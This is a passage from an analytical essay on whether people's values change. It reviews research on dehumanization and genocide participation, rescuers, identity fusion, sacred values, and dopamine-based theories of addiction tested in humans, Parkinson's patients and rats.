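Participants were more willing to hurt a stranger for money when they knew less about him, and imagining hurting him for money made them see less of a mind in him. Neither effect occurred when they thought he deserved to be hurt. They saw more of a mind in a sleeping man if they imagined punishing him, perhaps because it seems pointless to punish someone who can't understand the punishment.

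The thumb experiment is the weakest part of the evidence. The description had a clear effect when the motive was money and none when it was punishment, but the difference between these two results could be due to chance (P = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" also doesn't deny that he is human. People may find it harder to hurt someone once they know his name and something about him.

Other researchers have also found dehumanization in moral punishment. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, people who felt more outrage at a crime dehumanized the offender more, and those who dehumanized him wanted a harsher sentence. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports six further studies that favour Over's view, since punishment decisions were predicted by how bad people thought someone's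 character was.

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "dehumanization" to mean two things. Rai and colleagues measured whether people overlook a victim's mind. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, studied people who openly deny that a group is fully human. In the usual test, participants see five figures, from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and rate how evolved the group is. Landry and colleagues combined 120 studies with about 128,000 participants and found that dehumanization correlated with support for violence at 0.35, compared with 0.16 for dislike. When they considered both together, dislike added almost nothing to the prediction.

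Most of those studies had measured dislike only as coldness towards a group, which is a poor measure of hatred. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Indian Hindus and Muslims, and also asked about anger, contempt, disgust and hatred. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples. When asked, 59 per cent of 1,180 people who had given a group a low rating said they meant it literally.

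In an experiment with 753 Americans, some participants read about and watched Russian soldiers who regretted invading Ukraine. These participants supported war crimes against Russian soldiers less than participants who saw nothing, by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. Landry and colleagues attribute much of this difference to less dehumanization. But a soldier who disobeys orders and feels remorse also seems less guilty, so Fiske and Rai would have predicted the same result. All these surveys measure support for violence, not what people do.

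Nazi propaganda gives some support to both sides. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, analyzed 140 pieces published between 1927 and 1945. In passages about Jews, they counted words for feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for thought and intention, such as "plan". Words for feelings became slightly rarer in these passages in the years before July 1941, the study's date for the start of the Holocaust, but more common in other passages. This fits the idea that the propagandists were discouraging pity.

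After July 1941, words for thought and intention became more common in passages about Jews, and many of them suggested evil plans. Landry and colleagues think the propagandists may have begun to present Jews as cunning demons. But such words increased by almost the same amount in passages about other subjects, so the increase alone is weak evidence of a new attitude to Jews. The researchers had enough text for only 58 of the 210 months, with the largest gaps before the killing began.

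Killers may also start to dehumanize their victims only after killing some of them. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* describes an argument by the sociologist Aliza Luft, based on Rwanda and the Holocaust, that dehumanizing language can help perpetrators cope with guilt and trauma. Browning explains the change in the salesman from Bremen in a similar way.

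### Fear and neighbours in Rwanda

The killers in Rwanda often knew their victims, so distance and ignorance explain little of the killing. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army, had been at war with the Hutu-led government since 1990. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists in the government and army then organized the killing of Tutsi and called on ordinary Hutu to join in.

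For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers and accomplices who had confessed. He estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the violence, equivalent to 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men of working age. By that estimate, about a million such men did not take part.

Most of the prisoners told Straus that they had got on well with their Tutsi neighbours, and many had Tutsi relatives. Few mentioned a long-standing hatred. They said they had joined the attacks mainly because of pressure from other Hutu, who threatened to punish anyone who refused. They also talked about the war, because they believed that the rebels had killed the president and would kill them next, and officials told them that all Tutsi were accomplices.

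These accounts may be as self-serving as other perpetrators' testimony. Straus also chose men who had confessed, so he heard less from those who still denied everything or thought they had done nothing wrong. But it is harder to lie about having Tutsi relatives than about having had good intentions, and a man with Tutsi relatives probably did not regard Tutsi as vermin before the war.

If the prisoners told the truth, many of them changed their beliefs about who was dangerous without changing what they valued. A father who joins an attack because he thinks the neighbours will murder his children is acting on his attachment to them. This is consistent with the fixing claim, since only his beliefs about how to protect his children have changed. But that attachment was supposed to keep him from doing terrible things, and here it helps motivate him to join the attack.

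Fear cannot explain why one man joined and his neighbour didn't, since both had heard the same rumours. Omar McDoom, another political scientist, accepts that the war made many Hutu see Tutsi as a threat, but he studied who took part within a single community. In work published in 2013 and 2014, he found that men were more likely to participate if someone in their household or a close neighbour did. Participants also had larger social networks than other men and more ties to other participants, and ties to relatives and neighbours seemed to matter most.

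Lee Ann Fujii reached a similar conclusion in *Killing Neighbors* (2009), based on long interviews in two rural communities. She was more sceptical than Straus that fear or hatred of Tutsi explained why ordinary people joined. Local leaders recruited through family and friends, and men who might not have attacked anyone alone went along with the group. Taking part in the killing then helped to hold the group together.

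These findings suggest that attachment drew some men into the genocide. They don't prove it, because sociable men may have been easier for recruiters to find, and both researchers relied on what people remembered about their relationships years later. Still, a lonely man with no cousins among the attackers may have been less likely to be recruited than a popular one.

### People who killed some and saved others

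Some of the men Fujii studied killed in a group but helped Tutsi when they were alone. A man might join an attack and hide a friend on the same day, or let someone he knew slip past a roadblock. These men could evidently still feel pity and act on it when no one was watching. They rarely helped strangers, so their pity may have been limited to people they knew.

In *The Complexity of Evil*, Williams (2020) does not divide people into perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers, because one person can be all of these and a victim as well. He interviewed former members of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. They include a child guard whom the regime later turned on and a man Williams describes as a coerced killer with a conscience. Killers in Rwanda could usually say which group their victims belonged to, but the Khmer Rouge also hunted for hidden enemies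 within their own revolution, so a loyal member could suddenly become a suspect.

Williams separates motives from things that make killing easier. A motive may come from a person's group, from how he sees the victims, or from what he hopes to gain, and Williams thinks most motives are ordinary. By this distinction, dulling a person's feelings with distance or alcohol would make killing easier but wouldn't give him a reason to kill, as loyalty and fear can. Few of the policemen at Józefów would have shot anybody just because they felt less pity than usual.

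Loyalty can also lead people to save lives. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner studied 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi Europe. They judged that 37 per cent first helped because of direct empathy with the victims, 11 per cent because of independent moral principles, and 52 per cent mainly because of the norms of a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network. Most rescuers started helping after someone asked them to.

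This is hard to reconcile with the view that good people followed their feelings while everyone else followed their group. A villager whose pastor asked him to hide a family was responding to some of the same pressures as a Rwandan farmer whose cousin asked him to join an attack. However, the rescuers described their motives some forty years later, and empathy and group norms are not always easy to tell apart. A person who feels sorry for a refugee may also know that his congregation would expect him to help.

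### Pain as part of belonging

People also accept pain and danger for a group. In some rituals, the pain is part of the act's value. At the festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius, Hindu devotees pierce their skin with needles and hooks and walk for hours to a temple. The anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and his colleagues reported in 2013 that participants who said they felt more pain gave more money to the temple afterward. They still felt pain, but it didn't put them off their religion.

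Memory may help them return. Xygalatas and his colleagues also studied villagers in San Pedro Manrique, Spain, who walk barefoot over burning embers every summer. The walkers remembered being calm, but monitors showed that their hearts had beaten fastest during the walk. By the learning rule described earlier, a frightening experience should make a person less eager to repeat it. But if he remembers being calm and the village admires him for walking, he may well expect the next walk to be rewarding.

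Psychologists call a felt oneness with a group *identity fusion*. In one test, people look at pairs of circles, one for themselves and one for the group, and choose the pair that best shows the relationship. Those who choose the pair with their own circle entirely inside the group's count as fused. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues reported in 2010 that about three-quarters of fused Spaniards said they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save five other Spaniards, compared with about a quarter of those who weren't fused.

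People can say this without ever having to act on it, so evidence from real fighters is more useful. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions in Libya in 2011. Nearly all were fused with both their families and their battalions. When they had to choose one group, 45 per cent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of those who had provided support behind the lines. Most front-line fighters therefore still put their families first. Shared danger may have strengthened the bond with the battalion, or men with stronger bonds may have volunteered for the front.

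### Willingness to die for a sacred value

A *sacred value* is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that required giving up something they considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding money to the deal made these people angrier and more supportive of violence. They reacted less badly if the other side also gave up something sacred. The money failed because it insulted them, so strong feelings were protecting the value.

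Nafees Hamid, Clara Pretus, Scott Atran and colleagues (2019) scanned 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant Islamist group. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They gave higher ratings for their sacred values and, while rating them, showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and other areas that help people weigh costs and consequences.

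The scans can't establish that these men decided without weighing what they would lose by dying. If they did, their fear was present but played no part in the decision. However, people also use these areas less when a question is easy, and the men may have considered the matter long before. Nobody in the scanner was in danger, so the results are weak evidence of how afraid the men would be when facing death.

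The men's commitment also depended partly on other people. The researchers showed them ratings that supposedly came from their peers. When these peers seemed less willing to fight and die, the men lowered their own ratings, even for sacred values. In a related experiment, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) studied 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona. Half played a computer game in which the other players stopped passing them the ball, and these men became more willing to fight and die for values they had not previously treated as sacred. A few minutes of rejection seems to have changed which values felt worth dying for, though it probably did not change the men's values permanently.

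### Whether the fear disappears

Even suicide attackers, who seem to be the clearest case of people losing the fear of death, may still feel it. The psychologist Ariel Merari and his colleagues (2010) examined 15 Palestinians whom Israeli forces had caught before they could carry out a suicide attack, and several recalled being afraid or hesitating. The researchers also found suicidal tendencies in six of the 15, and in none of a comparison group of other militants. For those six, dying may have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared. The sample is small, and people who carried out their attacks may have hesitated less.

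Hunger strikers have much longer to change their minds. In 1981 Irish republican prisoners at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland refused food to win recognition as political prisoners. Ten of them died after fasts of 46 to 73 days. Hunger pangs usually fade within the first few days of a fast, which removed some of the temptation to eat. But the men later suffered vomiting and failing eyesight, and any of them could have ended this by accepting a meal. Each man who died had to overrule his distress repeatedly for weeks. Strong feelings also helped him continue, since giving up would have felt like betraying the friends who had already died.

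The prisoners had belonged to the republican movement before the hunger strike, so their deaths are poor evidence that their values had changed. The strike began to collapse when relatives asked doctors to treat men who had lost consciousness. Laurence McKeown had gone 70 days without food when his mother asked doctors to treat him. He survived and remained a republican.

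## How addictive drugs alter the learning of value

An addictive drug acts on the reward signal that normally corrects people's estimates of what is worth seeking, so it can affect people who know exactly what it is doing to them. A doctrine changes what people do through claims, for instance that pity is weakness or that the neighbours are about to attack. People may or may not believe these claims, and others can argue with them, whereas a drug's effect involves no claim to dispute.

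Nearly all addictive drugs raise dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control motivation and action. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* (Poisson, Engel and Saunders, 2021) describes several ways this happens. Nicotine and alcohol excite dopamine neurons directly. Cocaine and amphetamine stop cells from reabsorbing the dopamine they release. Opioids and cannabis reduce the activity of other cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons.

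### A signal that normally fades

If a cue always comes before a reward, dopamine neurons that at first fired in a burst at the reward gradually come to fire at the cue instead. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes this shift as a hallmark of neurons that signal prediction errors.

The animal can still enjoy the reward. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. Someone who pays for one soda and gets one learns nothing new about the machine, but the soda tastes just as good.

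Experimenters can stop the signal from fading. In the light-stimulation experiment mentioned earlier, *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013), researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats drank sugar water they already expected. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. The same stimulation between trials did not have this effect, so the timing mattered. In a follow-up, the researchers stimulated the neurons when the expected sugar failed to arrive, and the rats were slower to give up looking for it. An artificial burst of dopamine activity can therefore make an animal learn as if a reward were better than expected, and can also weaken what it learns when a reward is missing.

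### A term that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that drugs do something similar every time a person takes them. In his model, part of the dopamine burst comes from the ordinary comparison between reward and expectation, and part comes straight from the drug. Leaving out the worth of whatever happens next, his rule is:

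error = the larger of (reward received − old estimate + D) and D

As in the basic learning rule, each experience then adds α times this error to the estimate.

D is the drug's own contribution to the error. It is zero for an ordinary reward, so the estimate stops rising when it matches the reward. With a drug, the error can never fall below D, however high the estimate already is.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, D is 0.5, the drug and an ordinary reward both give a real reward of 1, and both estimates start at 0. The first experience of the ordinary reward produces an error of 1 and raises its estimate to 0.1. The first dose of the drug produces an error of 1.5 and raises its estimate to 0.15. After the eleventh dose, the drug's estimate is above 1, the real reward it provides. But the error stays at 0.5, so every later dose adds another 0.05.

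| Times experienced | Ordinary reward | Drug | Drug if learning could cancel D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 | 1.50 |

The last column uses the same numbers but lets the error fall to zero. The estimate then settles at 1.5, as if the drug were a better reward. The endless growth therefore comes from the assumption that learning can never cancel the drug's effect, not from the size of that effect. Redish's own simulations used a D of only 0.025, so the drug was barely more attractive than an equal natural reward at first but became much more attractive with repeated use. This would explain how casual use could turn into addiction even if the drug's effect on dopamine never changed.

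Each dose makes the mistaken estimate worse, whereas in the earlier example of the man and his old friend, each evening together corrected it. Abstaining doesn't correct it either, because in the model the estimate falls only when the person goes through the usual steps to get the drug and doesn't receive it. Redish acknowledged that even then, a simple decline doesn't match how animals behave, since they can return to an old behaviour after they seem to have unlearned it.

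Redish also thought it highly unlikely that the estimate grows without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. He ran a version in which dopamine became 1 per cent less effective with each dose. The estimates then stayed finite, and the simulated user behaved much as before.

### Whether an expected drug still teaches

Researchers can test the model with Kamin's blocking experiment. Rats normally learn nothing about a second cue for food they already expect. But if a drug always produces a prediction error, they should learn about a second cue for the drug.

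Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and, as Redish reports, found that rats showed blocking with the drug, just as they would with food. A 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues also conflicted with Redish's model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose adds some.

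In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues tested whether the model might apply to only some animals. All their rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine still learned about the new cue when nicotine was the reward.

This result supports the model for a minority of rats, but it doesn't explain why the drug's signal fades in most of them. The pattern is at least consistent with human drug use. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of those prescribed opioids for pain develop problems with them. A model in which every dose raises the drug's value for everyone can explain these figures only if most people stop early.

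Redish's model did better with another prediction, that trained animals would show two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. Aragona and colleagues found both in 2009, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, an area of the striatum. The surge at the cue occurred in its core and the surge from the drug in its outer shell, so the brain doesn't seem to send out the single combined signal that the model assumes.

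Later models added processes that Redish had left out. In some, a rat presses a lever for cocaine to keep the amount in its body near a target level, which explains why it presses less often when each dose is larger. Redish thinks these models may describe animals that use a drug without becoming addicted. In a 2010 model, Piray and colleagues proposed that drugs speed up habit learning and disrupt the part of the brain that plans ahead.

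By 2008, Redish and colleagues had come to see addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. One person may overvalue the drug, while another takes it out of habit or gives too little weight to the future. A teenager may start smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make girls like him. He is pursuing something he already wanted, so his smoking is no evidence that his values have changed.

### Wanting more without liking more

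Redish's model describes how a drug affects learned estimates, but not how it affects pleasure. In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, came to doubt this after Berridge studied rats' facial reactions to tastes. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' striatums, the rats stopped eating and drinking on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more.

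Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking". They call this wanting *incentive salience*. It makes a cue, such as the sight of a syringe, grab a person's attention and draw them towards the drug. It can work without the person's awareness. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

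Robinson and Berridge first published the theory in 1993. It holds that repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to drug cues. This change, called *sensitization*, can last for years after the person stops. People therefore want the drug more, while their pleasure in it may stay the same or decline. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

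Critics have objected that addicts often still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge reply that their theory never required pleasure to fall. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their original paper showed pleasure falling.

Wanting depends on a person's current state as well as on what they have learned. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) combines a cue's learned value with the state of the brain when the cue appears. An urge can therefore surge when someone is stressed, without any new experience of the drug. Urges also depend on the setting. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until landing approaches. A purely learned estimate of how good cigarettes are would hardly change during the flight.

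Researchers have produced something close to wanting without any liking in rats. They stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever the rats came near a rod that gave them mild shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice, but the stimulated rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Nothing suggested that the shocks had stopped hurting. However, the experimenters were interfering with the rats' brains at the time, so the result proves only that such wanting is possible.

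*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cautions more generally that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two tend to separate when something interferes artificially with dopamine. Addictive drugs interfere with dopamine in this way, so this is a weak objection to a theory of drug addiction. But it is a good reason not to assume that a soldier's loyalty or a believer's devotion also involves wanting without liking.

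If the theory is right, feeling and the reward signal can diverge, so a defender of the fixing claim has to choose which one fixes values. If pleasure does, the drinkers in the ten-year study should have valued alcohol about as much at the end as at the beginning. If the reward signal does, they should have come to endorse drinking more as their wanting grew. Robinson and Berridge say that severely addicted people often sincerely want to quit, which counts against the reward-signal version. But craving a drug strongly while wanting to quit doesn't support the pleasure version either, because the person may reject a drug that still gives them great pleasure.

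### Compulsions caused by medicine

People who use cocaine for years may have differed from other people before they first tried it, and their lives also change in many ways besides the drug's effects. Patients with Parkinson's disease offer a better test of what dopamine does by itself. The disease destroys dopamine neurons and causes stiffness, tremor and slow movement. To relieve these symptoms, patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Most have no history of drug addiction, yet some begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

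Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a survey of more than 3,000 patients in which 14 per cent had an impulse control disorder, and a third of those had more than one. It also cites a French study in which 46 per cent of patients taking dopamine agonists developed one within five years. The figures are compatible because the survey counted people affected at the time, whether or not they took agonists, while the French study counted new cases over five years among those who did.

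| Behaviour | Patients affected (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Any of these disorders, at the time of the survey | 14 |
| Any of these disorders, within five years on agonists | 46 |
| Compulsive gambling | 3–8 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 2–8 |
| Compulsive use of the medication itself | 3–4 |

The last three ranges come from *Non-Motor Symptoms*, a review of the disease's less visible effects. Researchers also use different definitions and questionnaires, which *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations* calls a considerable problem when comparing studies.

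The medication seems to be the main cause. Robinson and Berridge report that patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* reports that, among patients who fell ill unusually young, those who had taken agonists had seven times the risk. It adds that lowering the dose usually helps to control the behaviour. The Brazilian *Guidelines for Parkinson's disease management part II* reports that an international expert panel recommends reducing the agonist gradually until the problem resolves, but notes that nobody has done a high-quality controlled study of treatment. Doctors therefore have good reason to expect improvement, but they have no reliable figure for how many patients recover completely.

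*Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* notes that treating the disorder with a lower dose often makes it harder for patients to move. Patients who try to stop the behaviour can also become anxious and depressed. Medication is not the only factor. Men, younger patients and people with earlier addictive tendencies are at greater risk, and more than half of the patients on agonists in the French study had not developed a disorder after five years.

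Redish's original model doesn't explain these cases well. In the model, taking the drug causes a burst of dopamine, so the patient should come to crave the pill. A few do crave their levodopa, and some of them visit several neurologists to get more. Robinson and Berridge note that these patients don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. But most of the compulsions involve something other than the drug, such as a slot machine. An agonist, which stimulates receptors all day, may hide the drop in dopamine that should follow a loss. The gambler would then learn from his wins but not his losses, much like the rats that kept looking for sugar when stimulation masked its absence.

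Robinson and Berridge favor sensitization as the explanation, and a brain-imaging study gives it some support. Levodopa released more dopamine in patients with compulsions than in other patients while they looked at addiction-related pictures. The study doesn't show whether this stronger response came before the compulsions, since months of gambling could also have made the pictures more exciting.

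If a man first gambles while taking a new drug and stops when his doctor lowers the dose, his gambling looks much more like a temporary urge than value drift. But the rates measure behaviour, not what patients thought of gambling while they were doing it. Patients often hide these problems out of embarrassment. That suggests they disapprove of what they are doing, though a man may also hide his gambling because he knows his wife would disapprove.

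### Relief, habit and weakened control

The oldest alternative to these theories is that addicts take drugs to escape *withdrawal*, the distress felt after a drug wears off. In 1974 Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that a drug produces a pleasant state, followed by an unpleasant one as the body restores its balance. With repeated use the unpleasant reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, so the person needs the drug to feel normal. George Koob and his colleagues later linked this reaction to the brain's stress systems.

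If addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, they are acting on an ordinary desire to stop suffering, and their values need not have changed. Withdrawal does motivate many people, but Robinson and Berridge argue that it can't be the main cause of addiction, because people relapse months after it has ended, and because cocaine is highly addictive though its withdrawal symptoms are often fairly mild. Craving can also grow while withdrawal fades. Rats that have gone a month without a drug often seek it more eagerly than they did in the first few days.

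Both sides can cite changes in dopamine as evidence. Poisson and colleagues report that rats allowed to take cocaine for many hours a day show a weaker dopamine response to it, which fits the idea that they take more to make up for a loss. Rats that take it in short binges show a stronger response, even though they take much less overall. Robinson and Berridge add that the stronger response also appears in rats with long access if researchers test them 30 days after their last dose. The weaker response may therefore be a temporary effect that hides a more lasting one.

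Other researchers think that addiction is a *habit*, meaning an action that no longer depends on its outcome. To test for a habit, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing by pairing it with nausea. A rat with little training stops pressing, but a rat with long training may continue, and several drugs bring on this stage sooner. Over the same period, dopamine signals become stronger in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits. Blocking activity there reduces cocaine and alcohol use only in animals that have been taking the drug for a long time.

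The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described a lapse that habit explains well. He had just eaten an apple and was telling a caller that this was an excellent way to avoid smoking when the caller pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. His values hadn't changed, and he hadn't noticed what he was doing. But habit is a weaker explanation for a man who spends all day finding money, a dealer and a safe place to use. As Redish remarks, an addict who robs a convenience store to pay for drugs is not carrying out a well-practised routine. The evidence from the dorsolateral striatum is ambiguous, since people with cocaine addiction who release more dopamine there in response to drug cues also report more craving.

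Another theory is that addicts have normal desires, but damage or other changes in the frontal cortex have weakened their ability to resist them. Robinson and Berridge accept that this happens and that drugs can cause it, but they think the unusually strong urge is the main problem. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* argues that Robinson and Berridge concentrate on the growth of motivation and neglect the processes that ought to limit it. The Parkinson's cases don't settle which view is right, because scans of affected patients suggest both greater sensitivity to reward and poorer self-control.

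Relapse alone can't show whether a drug has made urges more frequent or weakened control over them. Suppose a man who has given up heroin has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others. His chance of getting through 300 urges without a lapse is about 5 per cent. If sensitization doubles the number of urges to 600, his chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. It falls to about the same figure if he still has 300 urges but weakened control lowers his chance of resisting each one to 98 per cent.

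## What people and animals give up for drugs, and when they stop

A rat alone in a cage will usually learn to press a lever that delivers cocaine. This shows that cocaine is rewarding, but not what the rat would give up for it, because the cage contains nothing else to want. Researchers have to offer the rat a choice to find that out.

### Sweet water and company

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats eight choices a day between an injection of cocaine and 20 seconds of drinking water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The water was preferred by 94 per cent of the rats, and they still preferred it when the researchers raised the dose of cocaine sixfold. Eleven other rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks and more than tripled their intake, but none of them preferred cocaine once they could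 choose.

Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by requiring more lever presses for the water. On average, the rats chose the two rewards equally often when water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine. Judging by effort alone would have given the wrong preference. When the same laboratory offered rats one reward at a time and kept raising the number of presses required, they worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for water. Cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose made them press more. The difference disappeared when the researchers left ten minutes between rewards for the stimulation to wear off.

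Marco Venniro and his colleagues let rats choose between drugs and company. One lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin, and the other opened a door to a second rat for a minute. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), an account by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that the rats chose the companion more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. According to the scientific paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), they preferred company regardless of the dose or how addicted they seemed. Company protected the rats less well if it came after a delay or if the researchers punished them for choosing it.

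Why the rats stopped taking methamphetamine also affected their later craving. When the researchers took the drug away, females pressed the lever about 25 times in a half-hour test on the first day and about 38 times on day 15, while males went from about 15 presses to 35. Rats that had given up the drug for a companion pressed about 20 times on both days.

Alcohol gave the opposite result. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In a second group, every rat preferred alcohol to meeting a stranger, even those that had lived alone for weeks and worked harder than other rats for company. *Rats choose alcohol over social reward in an operant choice procedure* (Marchant, McDonald and colleagues) found the same preference in a different laboratory.

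| Drug | Alternative | What the rats chose |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Sweetened water | 94 per cent of rats preferred the water |
| Methamphetamine or heroin | Another rat | The companion, in more than 90 per cent of choices |
| Alcohol | Sweetened water | About 85 per cent of rats did not choose alcohol |
| Alcohol | A cagemate | 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol |

Few people would call alcohol more addictive than heroin, so a drug's place in such a ranking is a poor guide to how addictive it is for humans. The ranking depends on what else is on offer and how the researchers offer it. It also isn't always clear that company is what attracts the rat. In *Sensitivity of a fentanyl-vs.-social interaction choice procedure to environmental and pharmacological manipulations*, removing the partner did not change how often rats chose the opioid fentanyl. Nader (2021), in *The impact of social variables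 in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*, adds that nobody yet knows how best to vary the size of a social reward. A researcher can double a dose of heroin, but doubling the number of companions may not double how much a rat values them.

Company can also reduce drug seeking after the companion has gone. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained male rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine. Weeks after the last dose, they measured how much the rats still poked when exposed to the sights and sounds that had accompanied the drug. Rats that had just spent half an hour with two young rats poked less than rats that had spent it alone. Toy rats and anaesthetized rats had no such effect.

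The team also recorded 380 dopamine cells. Of these, 22 per cent responded only when the rats were seeking cocaine, 17 per cent only when they touched another rat, and 9 per cent both times. Zheng and colleagues concluded that largely separate groups of cells respond to company and to drug seeking, and that each group can inhibit the other. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because 31 per cent of the cells responded to cocaine seeking and 26 per cent to company, so about 8 per cent would respond to both by chance. But stimulating a pathway that leads mainly to the cells that respond to company protected rats from drug seeking much as company did. An attachment may therefore weaken a craving directly, as well as giving the animal something better to do.

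### Mothers, pups and cocaine

A mother's bond with her newborn is one of the strongest attachments in any mammal. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) tested how this bond competes with cocaine in rats. Each day for four days, they put a new mother in one compartment with her eight pups and later in another after a cocaine injection. On the eighth day after giving birth, she could move freely between the compartments for an hour. Neither pups nor cocaine were there, so the test measured which memory attracted her more.

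Pereira and Morrell deliberately chose a low dose of cocaine that would split untreated mothers fairly evenly, so the proportion of mothers who preferred each compartment doesn't show whether pups are generally worth more than cocaine. The change over time is more informative. In earlier experiments from Morrell's laboratory, many mothers preferred the pups' compartment soon after birth, groups of similar size preferred each compartment by day ten, and most mothers later preferred the one linked to cocaine. Agrati and Uriarte (2023), in *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior*, report that pups become less attractive to their mothers as they grow more independent, which may explain the later preference for cocaine.

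The mothers who preferred the cocaine compartment on day ten built nests, nursed, and carried stray pups back as well as the other mothers did. Their preference for that compartment was a poor guide to how they treated their pups when the pups were present.

Pereira and Morrell then injected a local anaesthetic into parts of the mothers' prefrontal cortex five minutes before the test. With the infralimbic cortex silenced, seven of nine mothers preferred the cocaine compartment and none preferred the pups'. With the neighbouring prelimbic cortex silenced, five of seven preferred the pups' compartment and none preferred the cocaine compartment. The mothers had learned nothing new between the injection and the test. Neither injection changed the preferences of mothers who had learned about only one of the two rewards, so these areas seem to help mothers choose between competing rewards. However,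 Pereira and Morrell used five times as much cocaine when they tested it without the pups, and the stronger preference this produced may have hidden a smaller effect of the injections.

Silencing the infralimbic cortex also disrupted mothering itself. None of the seven mothers gathered her whole litter, and three retrieved no pups at all. All the mothers had behaved normally that same morning, a day after an earlier injection. Rats can't report what they endorse, but a human mother who ignored her baby for an hour after such an injection would hardly have changed her values.

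### The minority that persist

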